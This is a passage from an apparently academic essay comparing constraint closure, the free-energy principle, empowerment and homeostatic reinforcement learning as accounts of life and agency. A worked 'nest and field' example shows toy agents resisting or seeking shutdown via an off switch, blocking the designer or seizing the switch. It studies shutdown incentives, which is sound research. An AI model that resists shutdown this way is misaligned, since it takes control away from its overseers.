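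Nave prefers a stricter idea, constraint closure, which Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno developed. A constraint is a structure that channels a process and stays unchanged during it. An enzyme, for example, speeds up a reaction and emerges from it intact. Over a longer period the enzyme degrades, and the cell has to build a replacement using ribosomes, the structures that assemble proteins. The ribosomes are constraints on this slower process, and they wear out too.

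A set of constraints C is closed if every member depends directly on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. If an arrow means "is needed to produce or repair",

$$\text{for every } C_i \text{ in } C:\quad C_j \rightarrow C_i \rightarrow C_k$$

where C_j and C_k also belong to C and may be the same constraint.

Nave tests the definition on an imaginary machine. An automatic digger clears a channel through soil that keeps collapsing, water flows down the channel and turns a wheel, and the wheel powers the digger. The machine seems lifelike in that the channel would disappear without the work it makes possible. But its constraints are not closed, because the channel depends on the digger and the wheel, and nothing in the system rebuilds either of them. In a cell, the enzymes, ribosomes and membrane are products of processes that other parts of the cell constrain.

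Nave concludes that machines can't have constraint closure, which is true of the machines in the examples but doesn't follow from the definition. Suppose the robots in a factory replaced one another's worn bearings and circuit boards, and also rebuilt the tools they used to make those parts. The factory would satisfy both conditions, and it would decay if this work stopped, though over decades instead of days. Nave could reply that metal parts are stable in themselves, but proteins also last for a while, so the difference seems to be how fast they decay. Nave acknowledges borderline cases among living things, such as animals that survive for years in a dried state.

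Even so, constraint closure makes clear what regulation leaves out. Whether a system has closure depends on which of its parts make which others, and a probability distribution over the system's states does not contain that information.

### Pebbles, beaches and cells

Some supporters of the free-energy principle had already noticed that it did not separate the living from the non-living. *Between pebbles and organisms* (van Es and Kirchhoff, 2021) shows how to give a pebble in a river a Markov blanket. The molecules on its surface are the sensory states, those just beneath them are the active states, and the rest are internal states. Because the pebble persists, its internal states count under the principle as minimising free energy, and so as making inferences about the river.

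One way to exclude pebbles is to require that a system's internal states vary a great deal. Friston has proposed information length as a measure of this. But a shingle beach also has a blanket, and its internal states vary more the larger it is, so a big enough beach might score as highly as a bacterium. Another option is to require that the system stay away from thermodynamic equilibrium by exchanging matter or energy with its surroundings. This excludes the pebble, which needs no such exchange to remain a pebble, but it admits the convection currents in a pan of heated water.

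Van Es and Kirchhoff use organisational closure, which they call operational closure, to distinguish autonomous systems from things like the pebble. A cell has it because its metabolism and membrane sustain each other. In their pebble example, the river's flow moves the pebble, and the movement grinds it smooth against hard objects in the river, but the grinding does not help keep the river flowing. These processes do not form a loop, so the pebble is not autonomous.

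The test works but does not use free energy, so Van Es and Kirchhoff try to restate it in terms of the free-energy principle. They assign a blanket to each process in the cell and another to the whole network. One process then enables another if its active states largely determine the other's sensory states and so keep them within the expected range.

They acknowledge problems with this restatement. The beach, too, is a Markov blanket containing smaller ones. Two processes can influence each other strongly by disrupting each other, so strong influence does not imply support. The restatement also makes the network too fragile. If each process can tolerate only the inputs it normally gets from the others, the failure of one should make all the others fail, whereas a real cell can often survive without one of its processes. They conclude that the free-energy principle can reproduce only "a limited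 version of autonomy".

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) use a similar construction to reply to Nave. Nave objected that an organism's material is always changing, so a modeller must already understand its organisation before drawing a blanket around it. Kiverstein and colleagues answer that nested blankets can represent this organisation. Component A enables component B if A's actions keep B's sensory states in the range B needs to remain viable, and B may do the same for A. They argue that if all the components support one another in this way, the system as a whole produces itself.

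The electricity grid shows why this reply is inadequate. A power station supplies the current that keeps the control centre's computers in their normal states, and the centre sends instructions that keep the station's turbines in theirs. They keep each other working, but neither builds the other. Nested blankets can therefore represent mutual support among existing parts, but not the production of those parts.

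### Habits in place of metabolism

Following earlier enactive work, Kiverstein and colleagues also suggest giving robots "sensorimotor autonomy", which rests on habits and does not require an agent to build its own body. Drinking coffee every morning strengthens the neural, muscular and environmental processes that make the habit likely to continue. If the person stops for long enough, the habit fades. A habit is therefore precarious in its own way, and a robot with habits could treat situations as better or worse according to whether they allowed those habits to continue.

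As a first demonstration that active inference could describe such a robot, Kiverstein and colleagues cite a simulated bacterium by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues. The bacterium could either run forward or tumble, which turned it in a new direction. It chose between these actions by their expected free energy, which depended on how well an action was likely to match its preference for rising sugar levels and how much it would learn from the action. It tumbled while it was still learning from tumbling, then ran when it expected to gain more from running. It reproduced at least some of the food-seeking of real bacteria. Kiverstein and colleagues treat a fall in free energy as a signal that the agent is doing well, and they regard the agent's response to this signal as a form of adaptivity.

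The simulation supports part of that claim, because the agent met both clauses of Di Paolo's definition with respect to sugar. But the agent's preference for sugar was part of the model it started with. Kiverstein and colleagues say the simulation illustrates sensorimotor rather than biological autonomy, and that no one has yet built formal models of sensorimotor autonomy in their sense.

Habits can also work against survival. A smoking habit sustains itself while it damages the smoker's lungs. An agent that protected its habits would have something of its own to maintain, but not necessarily its life.

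### Organisms with a history

In 2022 Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argued that attempts to merge the free-energy principle with enactive theory rest on misreadings. Bogotá, in *Where There is Life There is Mind… And Free Energy Minimisation?*, sets out their case and tries to answer it. One misreading concerns what an autopoietic system preserves. Such a system preserves its organisation, not its structure (its particular parts and their arrangement). Friston's papers describe systems as preserving their "integrity", and it is often unclear whether this means organisation or structure.

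The Markov blanket is also misread as a formal version of operational closure. Closure concerns which processes sustain one another, whereas a blanket concerns which variables carry information about others. An organism's processes can also extend beyond its skin or membrane, and some outside influences, such as X-rays that damage DNA, bypass the senses.

Precariousness is also hard to find in the formalism. Van Es and Kirchhoff suggest that the formalism already includes it, because the principle usually assumes that living things are in a non-equilibrium steady state, and a system in such a state needs continual exchange with its surroundings. But a fountain's jet also keeps its shape only while water flows through it, and the basin and nozzle survive when someone turns off the supply. The fountain needs the flow only to continue an activity, which is the weaker kind of dependence that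 Nave found in the control centre.

The deepest disagreement is about how living things change. A steady-state density fixes how often a system will be in each of its possible states. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue that living things change which states are possible. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly, which has wings, eats different food and can die in new ways. People acquire skills that change what they can do and what counts as doing it well. On this view, adaptivity involves changing the rules by which the system's states develop, so an adaptive system can't have a fixed density.

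Kiverstein and colleagues agree that adaptive behaviour depends on history, but deny that free-energy models exclude it. An agent that explores must sometimes let its free energy rise for a while to learn. They argue that such an agent needs "metastable" dynamics, in which its parts form temporary patterns, break them up and form new ones. They suggest that the loss of this flexibility may explain the rigid cycles of behaviour in obsessive-compulsive disorder.

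Metastability answers the complaint that free-energy systems must settle down. It also helps that the past's influence on a steady-state system fades only gradually, perhaps over longer than an animal's lifetime. But a metastable system may still be exploring a fixed set of possibilities, like a pinball moving forever among the same bumpers, whereas metamorphosis changes which possibilities there are.

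Supporters can also apply the steady state to a shorter period. Van Es and Kirchhoff call it an approximation that holds for a specified time, such as one daily cycle. A steady-state density for a single day can describe how a caterpillar regulates its water content that day, but not how it becomes a butterfly.

### When a boundary is also a blanket

Even where a steady state exists, the derivation needs more than a boundary between inside and outside. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2020) identifies technical problems in the argument of Friston's *Life as we know it*. Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr published their own discussion, *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020).

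A small calculation shows one difficulty. It is tempting to assume that if the outside can affect the inside only through a boundary, then the boundary must be a Markov blanket. Consider the clerk in a windowless office who relies on a dial for the outdoor temperature. Suppose this dial responds slowly to the weather, and a second dial on the clerk's desk responds slowly to the first. Let η be the outdoor temperature, s the first dial and μ the second, each measured from its average:

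$$\dot\eta=-\eta+\omega_1,\qquad \dot s=\eta-s+\omega_2,\qquad \dot\mu=s-\mu+\omega_3$$

The ω terms are independent random fluctuations, each with strength Γ = 1. The weather reaches the second dial only through the first. If the first dial were a blanket, then once its reading was known, the covariance between the weather and the second dial would be zero. In the steady state it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\eta,\mu\mid s)=\frac14-\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac78}{\frac32}=-\frac1{24}$$

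The second dial's reading partly reflects the past. If the first dial reads 10 degrees and the second still reads 12, the first has probably been falling, so the air outside is probably colder than 10. Someone who knows the first dial's present reading can therefore still learn something about the air outside from the second.

The discrepancy disappears when influences run equally in both directions. Suppose three identical metal blocks in a row exchange heat with their neighbours, and each slowly loses heat to the air. If their random fluctuations are equally strong, the middle block is an exact blanket between the other two. But many influences between an organism and its surroundings run only one way, as when the sun warms a lizard.

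*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), by Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, examines linear systems with random noise, because a principle that fails in such simple cases is unlikely to hold in complicated ones. As Kiverstein and colleagues summarise the result, the derivation showing that the interior descends a free-energy gradient on average requires a blanket. It also assumes that the circulating part of the flow, the Q term in the steady-state equation, does not directly link inside and outside. In the systems studied, these conditions permit only fully symmetrical interactions between agent and environment. But an adaptive agent regulates its relation to the environment and the environment does not do the same, so the mathematics would fit the metal blocks better than the lizard.

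Supporters conceded part of this critique. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that earlier papers were ambiguous about how a system's most probable state moves. But they argue that the critics misinterpret how surprisal relates to free energy, especially the gradients and minima of the two quantities. In a separate comment, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) calls two of the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal. He accepts that the state-based version of the principle is inappropriate for certain simple systems.

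Kiverstein and colleagues reply that the critics expect too literal a match between model and organism. They treat the blanket as a deliberate idealisation, which a real system may violate temporarily while conforming to it on average. The dials give this reply some support. The remaining correlation between the weather and the second dial is only about −0.04, so treating the first dial as a blanket would introduce little error. But the error need not be small in other systems, and Pearson's simulated chemical spots had thin boundaries that failed as blankets. A modeller therefore has to check each case, which is a more modest position than deriving the behaviour of everything that exists.

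Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing a blanket is. In the example of two pendulums hanging from a beam, Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the beam as the blanket. Vicente Raja and colleagues ask why it should not be the layer of atoms on each pendulum's surface. Bogotá replies that a blanket is a boundary within a statistical model, and a modeller can place it sensibly only after working out which processes belong to the organism. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but Bogotá thereby concedes Nave's point that an account of the organism's organisation has to come first. And if a blanket is part of a model, a cell does not produce it in the way it produces its membrane.

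### Paths that end in death

Sakthivadivel conjectures that a version of the principle based on paths would restore its explanatory power. Bogotá uses the same version, which needs no steady state, to answer the objection about history. For a system that moves according to ẋ = f(x) + ω, the surprisal of a path is, leaving out a constant and a correction term,

$$-\ln p(\text{path}\mid x_0)=\frac{1}{4\Gamma}\int\big(\dot x-f(x)\big)^2\,dt$$

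Here x₀ is the starting state, ẋ is how fast the state actually changes, and f(x) is how fast it would change without random fluctuations. A path has the lowest surprisal when ẋ always equals f(x). So a caterpillar's transformation can be a highly probable path, even though the animal never returns to its earlier states.

The path-based version therefore allows for development, but it weakens the connection between low surprisal and staying alive. A Pacific salmon typically dies soon after it swims upriver and spawns, so a path that ends in death has lower surprisal than one in which the salmon goes on living. The formula likewise gives low surprisal to the path of any animal that declines in the usual way. To connect low surprisal with survival, a modeller has to end the path before death or add a preference for staying alive.

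### Truth by definition

Friston called an early argument for the principle "somewhat tautological", and Van Es and Kirchhoff's explanation of the principle helps show why. They begin with the range of states within which a system stays intact, and say that an intact system stays within this range "by definition". They then describe the states inside the range as probable and those outside as improbable, so a system that keeps its surprisal low also stays intact.

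The opening step is true by definition and explains nothing about how any system survives. The move from "viable" to "probable" is an empirical claim, and it is sometimes false. Standing on one's head is improbable but harmless, while chronic high blood pressure is common but harmful. A modeller who defines the range by what the system can survive needs separate knowledge of what would kill it. If the range is instead defined by frequency, saying that the system usually stays within it only restates the definition. The principle appears to explain survival when an argument switches from one definition to the other.

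In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston responds to a different charge, from Kirchhoff's 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*. Kirchhoff had earlier co-written papers supporting the principle. As Friston reports it, Kirchhoff argues in the book that the brain can count as making probabilistic inferences only if we idealise it. Friston compares this to the joke about a physicist who can help a dairy farmer only if the cows are spherical and in a vacuum.

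Friston holds that the free-energy principle's description of brain activity as inference can be exact, but that researchers introduce simplifications when they derive particular theories from it. His example is predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its predictions. Deriving this theory from the principle requires three approximations.

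If the equivalence is exact, Friston has a good answer to the charge of idealisation, but the charge of tautology becomes harder to answer. Two exactly equivalent descriptions always predict the same behaviour. Calling the activity inference may suggest new experiments or make calculations easier, but it can't add a prediction that the equations of motion don't already give. Predictive coding is more informative because it makes claims about the brain that could be wrong.

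Nave thinks this leaves free-energy theorists with an unattractive choice. They can treat talk of beliefs and goals as a convenient way of speaking, in which case the principle doesn't show that organisms have any. Or they can take such talk literally, and then pendulums have beliefs and goals too. Bogotá accepts the first option. On his account, living things really do make sense of their surroundings, and the free-energy principle models them as if they were performing inference, but it isn't a theory of what life or mind is. This position is consistent, but it gives up Kirchhoff's earlier claim that the principle should replace autopoiesis as an account of life, because the modeller now relies on autopoiesis to say what the model is about.

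### The free-energy principle on the five questions

1. What does the system maintain? In the state-based version, it maintains a pattern of typical states. An organism that keeps its organisation may change this pattern completely, as a caterpillar does, and a stone can keep its own pattern without maintaining anything.

2. Does the quantity register distance from the viability boundary? Surprisal registers distance from what is usual. The two often coincide for variables such as body temperature, which natural selection has kept within safe limits. They separate when a danger has become normal or when something new is harmless.

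3. Does a system that follows the objective move away from the boundary? As a description of whatever persists, the principle gives a system nothing to follow. An agent that an engineer programs to minimise expected free energy does have an objective, and it will avoid danger if its model predicts the danger and its preferences count against it.

4. Does the account explain how the system produces itself? No. The derivation assumes a blanket, and nested blankets show at most how existing parts keep one another working. Constraint closure describes self-production directly, without using free energy.

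5. Does the value belong to the system or to its designer? Low surprisal is a value of the system's own only if the system would fall apart in the states that its model makes improbable. That is so for a bacterium in many cases, because of its chemistry. The same equations can describe a control centre, whose 400 kilovolts matter to the people who need the electricity.

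## Both objectives scored on one small world, with an off switch

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation that has already arrived. An agent that plans also needs a score for observations it has yet to make, and active inference uses the expected free energy. For a plan π, this is

$$G(\pi)=\underbrace{\sum_o q(o\mid\pi)\ln\frac{q(o\mid\pi)}{p(o)}}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\sum_s q(s\mid\pi)\,H[p(o\mid s)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

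Here q(o|π) is the probability the agent predicts for observation o under plan π, and p(o) is the probability it prefers. Risk is the divergence of the predicted probabilities from the preferred ones, and it is zero only when the two match. Ambiguity is the average uncertainty about the observation that would remain if the agent knew the true state s, as when a worn dial gives varying readings at the same temperature. The agent favours plans with a low G. Because preferences are probabilities, they must add up to 1, so a designer who raises one must lower another.

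Kiefer attaches the preferences to observations, as above, while de Vries attaches them to states. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) calls such choices a convention and notes that several variants coexist. The choice makes no difference in the example below, because each state always gives the same reading and no other state gives it. Ambiguity is therefore zero everywhere, so only risk matters.

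### The nest and the field

An agent first chooses to live in a nest or in a field. In the nest, it can move safely to either of two corners. In the field, it can move to any of four spots, but each step carries a one-in-ten chance of death, which is an absorbing state. The score of each place depends only on what the agent can bring about once it is there.

In the nest, one-step empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. In the field, four spots would give 2 bits if the agent always survived. But one time in ten the agent dies, whichever spot it chose, and the reading "dead" carries no information about the action. The other nine times, the reading identifies the action exactly, so empowerment is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. A dead agent's empowerment is 0 bits.

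An agent that maximises its empowerment therefore moves to the field. Even if the move itself carried the same 10% risk of death, the agent's expected empowerment would be 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 bits, which is more than it has in the nest. Its chance of surviving ten steps in the field is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, whereas it could live indefinitely in the nest. Empowerment remains higher in the field until the chance of death reaches one half per step.

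An active inference agent's choice depends on its preferences. Suppose the designer gives the nest a preference of 0.9, the field 0.09 and death 0.01, and splits the first two figures equally among the corners and the spots. An agent that divides its time evenly between the corners has a risk of ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. For an agent that wanders evenly over the field, the risk is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.09}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.01}=2.30\ \text{nats}$$

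This agent stays in the nest. If the designer swaps the preferences for the nest and the field, the nest scores 2.41 nats and the field 0.23, so the agent, which picks the lower score, moves to the field. Death is as likely as before, and the agent's preference for it is still 0.01.

| Where the agent spends the step | Empowerment (higher is better) | Expected free energy, nest preferred (lower is better) | Expected free energy, field preferred (lower is better) |
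|---|---|---|---|
| Nest | 1 bit | 0.11 nats | 2.41 nats |
| Field | 1.8 bits | 2.30 nats | 0.23 nats |
| Dead | 0 bits | 4.61 nats | 4.61 nats |

The figures for the field assume that the agent wanders. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, explain why it would. They write the negative of risk as the entropy of the predicted outcomes plus their expected utility, where the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its preference. When the field is the preferred place, an agent that wanders and one that always goes to the same spot have the same expected utility, −1.80 nats. The wanderer's outcomes have an entropy of 1.57 nats, compared with 0.33 for the agent that keeps to one spot, so the wanderer's risk is 0.23 nats and the other agent's is 1.48. The entropy term matters more when the options differ less in utility,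 and Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that this is why people want more variety in chocolate bars than in cars.

### Looking further ahead

These scores cover a single step, and looking further ahead can reverse both agents' decisions. Suppose the agent has to remain in whichever place it picks. Its n-step empowerment in the field is then 2 × 0.9ⁿ bits, because it can affect the final reading only if it is still alive. Its empowerment in the nest stays at 1 bit. The field gives 1.06 bits at six steps but only 0.96 at seven, so an empowered agent that looks at least seven steps ahead stays in the nest.

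An active inference agent can add up the expected free energy of successive steps. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote do this and discount later steps by a factor γ. Death then has a total cost of

$$G_{\text{dead}}=\frac{-\ln p(\text{dead})}{1-\gamma}$$

because the agent pays the same cost at every step for ever. Consider the agent that prefers the field. With γ = 0.9, which in effect makes about ten steps count, a life in the field costs 23.0 nats and a life in the nest 24.1, so the agent still leaves. With γ = 0.99 the field costs 420 nats and the nest 241. The agent now gives up the place it prefers, because it would probably die there and then spend many steps in a state it disprefers.

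Survival therefore depends on two numbers the designer chooses, the preference for death and the discount. In their simulations, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave starvation a preference of one in a million, which with γ = 0.99 makes the total penalty for death about 1,382 nats. Their agents then lived far longer but kept to a small part of the grid, and most of their choices became nearly deterministic when energy was low. For the main experiments the researchers used a penalty of 100, equivalent by the formula to a preference of 0.37 for being dead, because it produced agents that both survived and explored. Only the agents that almost always took the best-scoring action behaved much the same at every setting.

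### Adding the switch

Now the designer installs a switch that turns the agent off permanently. Like death, "off" is an absorbing state with an empowerment of 0 bits. The formula does not include the designer's wishes, so the score is the same whether the agent is turned off by sabotage or at the planned end of a project.

The numbers support Guckelsberger and Salge's inference that an empowered robot would resist being shut down. Suppose the designer is coming to the nest to press the switch, and the agent can try to block the entrance with a 1% chance of success. Trying has an expected empowerment of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 bits, and letting the designer in has 0, so the agent tries. It would try even if failure destroyed it, because being destroyed and being off both score zero.

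The inference assumes that the agent's model includes the switch. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, distinguish objective empowerment, the control an agent could have, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. If the agent's model leaves out the switch, its subjective empowerment in the nest stays at 1 bit until shutdown, and it has no reason to guard the entrance.

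The agent can hinder a shutdown by taking control of the switch as well as by breaking it. If the agent can reach and press the switch, "off" becomes a third outcome it can bring about, and its empowerment in the nest rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If instead the designer presses the switch at random in one step out of ten, the agent's empowerment falls to 0.9 bits. With a one-step horizon, the agent therefore has more empowerment if it controls the switch than if it destroys it, although it would not then press it.

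For an active inference agent, the designer has to assign "off" its own preferred probability. If the nest has 0.89, the field 0.09, and death and "off" 0.01 each, the penalty is 4.61 nats for being off and 0.12 for being in the nest, so the agent resists being switched off. If it can escape only into the field, it goes there, because the penalty for the field is 2.30 nats even with the risk of death.

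If "off" now has a preference of 0.9, the nest 0.05, the field 0.04 and death 0.01, the penalty is 0.11 nats for being off, 3.00 for the nest and 3.03 for the field. This agent accepts shutdown, but it would also press the switch itself at the first opportunity, so it is no use to a designer who wants a robot that works until someone stops it. If the nest and "off" each have a preference of 0.45, both have a penalty of 0.80 nats and the agent is indifferent between them. A small change to either preference then makes the agent seek or resist shutdown.

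An active inference agent can thus choose to enter a state where it has no control. Wilson and colleagues, who include Polani and Friston, describe such a case. One arm of a T-shaped maze holds cheese and the other gives a shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Once the agent enters either arm, it stays there and makes the same observation from then on. A third location holds a cue that reveals where the cheese is.

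At the start, the agent has an empowerment of 1 bit. Going left and going right lead to the same uncertain mixture of cheese and shock, so they count as one action, and going to the cue is the other. After the agent sees the cue, all three actions lead to different observations, and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. Once the agent is in either arm, its empowerment is 0. The active inference agent goes to the cue, because the information there is worth 1 bit, and then enters the arm with the cheese.

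Wilson and colleagues emphasise the move to the cue. They conclude that an agent that minimises free energy gains empowerment by exploring, so empowerment need not be added as a separate objective. Moving into the arm, however, reduces the agent's empowerment from 1.58 bits to zero, so an agent that maximised one-step empowerment would stay at the cue and never eat the cheese. A switch with a preference of 0.9 has the same effect on an active inference agent as the cheese.

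### Restarts, certain shutdowns and what "off" looks like

If the designer always restarts the agent in the nest after three steps, "off" still has zero empowerment at a horizon of 3 or less. At a horizon of 4, the agent can choose once between two corners after the restart, so "off" scores 1 bit. The nest also scores 1 bit at that horizon, so the agent has no reason to resist. If the designer restarts it only four times in five, "off" scores 0.8 bits and the agent resists again. An agent that could otherwise remain in the field resists even when a restart is guaranteed, because its four-step empowerment in the field is 1.31 bits.

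This result conflicts with Guckelsberger and Salge's definition of death as the inability to recover without outside help. Only the designer can restart the agent, so by their definition it is dead for three steps. But the formula gives it the same score as an agent that never stopped working, because the final reading doesn't depend on who restarted it.

For an active inference agent that gives "off" a preferred probability of 0.01, three steps of shutdown carry 13.8 nats of surprisal, compared with 0.35 for three steps in the nest. The agent therefore resists a temporary shutdown too, unless the designer raises the preference for "off".

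If every course of action ends in permanent shutdown within the horizon, an agent that maximizes empowerment is indifferent among them, like the starving agents that saw no way to survive. An active inference agent that adds up its scores for each step can still prefer one plan to another. If the designer will certainly press the switch after two steps, every plan that keeps the agent alive until then has the same penalty for being off afterwards, but the agent can still spend those two steps in the place it prefers.

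The modeller also has to decide what observation stands for "off" in the equations, since a robot without power registers nothing. The choice hardly matters for empowerment, because an absorbing state scores 0 bits whatever its readings.

In active inference, the choice of how to score being off can reverse the agent's behaviour. A special "off" reading takes whatever preference the modeller gives it. If the modeller assumes instead that the last reading stays frozen, being off in a corner of the nest scores the same as sitting still there, and the agent has no reason to avoid the switch. The modeller could also stop adding up risk and ambiguity at shutdown, on the grounds that nobody is left to observe anything. Neither can be negative here, so stopping can never raise the total, and the agent prefers to be off unless its life matches its preferences perfectly. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's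 zero penalty for death has the same effect, since their formula gives death a preference of 1.

### The dark room

Critics of the free-energy principle have long asked why, if living things minimise surprisal, they do not find a dark, quiet room and stay there. In the world of the nest and the field, an agent that sought only predictable readings could do no better than to die. A dead agent gets the same reading forever, so its observations have an entropy of 0, while wandering gives 0.69 nats in the nest and 1.57 in the field.

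Friston, Thornton and Clark discuss this "dark-room problem" in a 2012 dialogue. Friston replies that a sensation is surprising only relative to a model. An animal whose model predicts a rich and stimulating environment will find a dark room surprising and leave it, while species that live in caves have models that predict darkness. In the example, the preferences serve as the model, and they raise the penalty for death from zero to 4.61 nats.

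Thornton doubts that this reply explains much. He argues that if the theory allows any model at all, it can fit any behaviour and is true by definition, and that if it allows none, it predicts that animals will behave very stupidly.

Sun and Firestone developed this objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). An animal's hunger in a dark room is easy to predict, as the philosopher Colin Klein had pointed out: it gets steadily worse, and then the animal dies. Hunger therefore doesn't explain why the animal would leave. If the animal leaves because it predicts that it does not linger in dark rooms, a similar prediction could explain anything it did. Sun and Firestone compare this kind of explanation to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it rewarding.

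Seth, Millidge and colleagues answer in *Curious Inferences* that expected free energy also rewards an agent for gaining information, which gives it a reason to explore. That reward may get the agent out of the room, but it does not keep the agent alive. To isolate the effect of curiosity, suppose there is no switch and the designer gives all seven readings (two corners, four spots and death) the same preference. The expected free energy of an agent that wanders is then 1.25 nats in the nest, 0.37 in the field and 1.95 when dead. The agent avoids death only because death always gives the same reading.

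Even this protection disappears if the agent scores one action at a time, as Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's agents did. Going to a particular corner of the nest now carries a penalty of 1.95 nats, the same as being dead, while going to a particular spot in the field carries a penalty of 1.62. The field's penalty is lower only because the agent might die there, which makes its predicted readings more varied. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote avoided this problem because their agents preferred everything equally except starvation, which they preferred less.

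Preferences can protect an agent only if it cannot easily change them. Sun and Firestone point out that a thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can remove the mismatch either by drinking or by no longer predicting that it will. In the example, an agent stuck in the field could swap how strongly it prefers the nest and the field, and so cut its cost from 2.30 nats to 0.23 without moving. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark respond in *Controlled Optimism* that some predictions about the body's internal condition carry great weight, or high precision, from birth. Schwartenbeck and colleagues treat an agent's goals as fixed and independent of what it senses.

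Whether the agent survives therefore depends on what it prefers. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) states that agents must minimise surprise to ensure their survival, and that minimising expected free energy achieves this by bringing about preferred outcomes. This ensures survival only if the agent can survive the outcomes it prefers, and the agent with a preference of 0.9 for "off" brings about an outcome it cannot survive.

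Natural selection shapes animals' preferences, and it does not always favour a long life. Godfrey-Smith (2026) gives the example of the male funnel-web spider, who can spend decades in his den ambushing passing prey. No female will come to him, so to mate he has to leave and face the uncertainties outside. A male that always stayed at home would avoid surprises but leave no descendants. Defenders of the free-energy principle can reply that the spider's model predicts that he will leave, as in the version of the example where the agent prefers the field. But then minimising surprisal leads him away from safety, and reproduction explains why he has such a model.

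### Formal bridges between the two objectives

The agents in these examples differ only in how they score the future. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Martin Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) separates the part of active inference that forms beliefs and predicts the results of actions from the part that ranks those results. The ranking part can be replaced, so an agent can keep the rest of active inference and maximise its empowerment instead of minimising expected free energy. Two agents with these different objectives could have identical beliefs about the nest and the field, including the risk of death, and still choose to live in different places.

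Kiefer looks for a closer relationship, in which one objective is a version of the other. He quotes a claim by Friston and colleagues that empowerment is a special case of active inference "when we can ignore risk", meaning when all plans are equally risky. For expected free energy as defined above, the claim does not hold in the example. Without risk, only ambiguity is left, and it is zero in the nest, in the field and in death, so the agent has no basis for choosing among them. Empowerment differs across the three, at 1, 1.8 and 0 bits respectively.

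As Kiefer explains, the formal result concerns a different quantity, the generalised free energy, which an agent lowers by spreading its probability over many plans. If each action is a plan and all are equally likely, the entropy of the plans is 1 bit in the nest and 2 bits in the field. This entropy equals empowerment in the nest but exceeds it by 0.2 bits in the field, because the agent dies there one time in ten and its reading then no longer reveals which action it took. The two quantities therefore match exactly only where observations fully reveal actions.

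Kiefer also works in the other direction, rewriting the information that plans provide about observations so that it resembles a free energy. One step in the derivation equates this mutual information with the entropy of the plans minus the entropy of the observations given the plans. This is wrong unless plans and observations have the same entropy. In the field, the formula would give 2 − 0.47 = 1.53 bits instead of 1.8.

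Kiefer's broader thesis does not depend on that step. He argues that both objectives are forms of constrained entropy maximisation, in which an agent seeks as much variety as some constraint allows. In the field, a wandering agent's outcomes have an entropy of 2.27 bits, or 1.57 nats, which counts in the field's favour under both objectives. Empowerment subtracts the 0.47 bits that come from the chance of death, which the agent does not control, leaving 1.8 bits. Active inference adds the expected utility, which is −3.88 nats when the agent prefers the nest, and the total of −2.30 nats is the negative of the risk. The two kinds of agent often behave alike because they share the entropy term, but one leaves the nest and the other stays because their constraints differ.

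Kiefer also questions whether death should count as a state without variety, because when a real organism dies, the boundary between it and its surroundings breaks down and its matter becomes more disordered. He directs this argument at occupancy agents, which seek variety and so ought to find such a death attractive. The two objectives also give different results for such a death here. Suppose a dead agent's sensors give one of sixteen equally likely readings at random, instead of a constant one. Its empowerment is still 0. An active inference agent with equal preferences for all twenty-two readings would now have a penalty of 0.32 nats for being dead and 1.24 for wandering in the field, so it would choose to die. If the designer gives the sixteen readings a combined preference of only 0.01, the penalty for death is 4.61 nats again.

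## Artificial agents given something to lose

In both empowerment and the free-energy principle, an agent's precariousness depends on its body or surroundings. Some researchers now propose making agents precarious deliberately, by giving them energy reserves that run down, parts that wear out or bills to pay.

A delivery robot might always return to its charger in time for any of several reasons. If its programmer rewarded it for keeping its battery full, its self-preservation comes from its objective. If its objective doesn't mention the battery, its self-preservation might come from its body, because its cameras and motors weaken as the charge falls and it has to recharge to keep control of anything. A robot with no objective at all might return because of selection, if its maker built a thousand robots with random habits and copied only those whose batteries never went flat. These robots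 behave alike on an ordinary day, but they may respond differently when someone comes to turn them off.

### A need written into the reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, and the designer decides what earns them. Homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin introduced in 2011, calculates the reward from the agent's internal state. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, explain it through a quantity called the drive, d. The drive is lowest when variables such as energy and temperature are at their set points, and it rises as they move away. The reward is the fall in the drive from one step to the next:

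$$r_t = d(H_t) - d(H_{t+1})$$

where H is the internal state. Suppose the drive is the square of the distance from the set point. An agent that is 4 units short of energy and eats 2 units lowers its drive from 16 to 4, for a reward of 12. The same meal earns 4 if the agent is 2 units short, and costs it 4 if it is already full.

Yoshida et al. (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several such rewards and found that those based on the change in drive worked best. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), Yoshida et al. also found that a reward given only for capturing food, which is the same whether the agent is full or starving, did not produce homeostatic behaviour.

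With a discount factor γ just below 1, the rewards over n steps add up to

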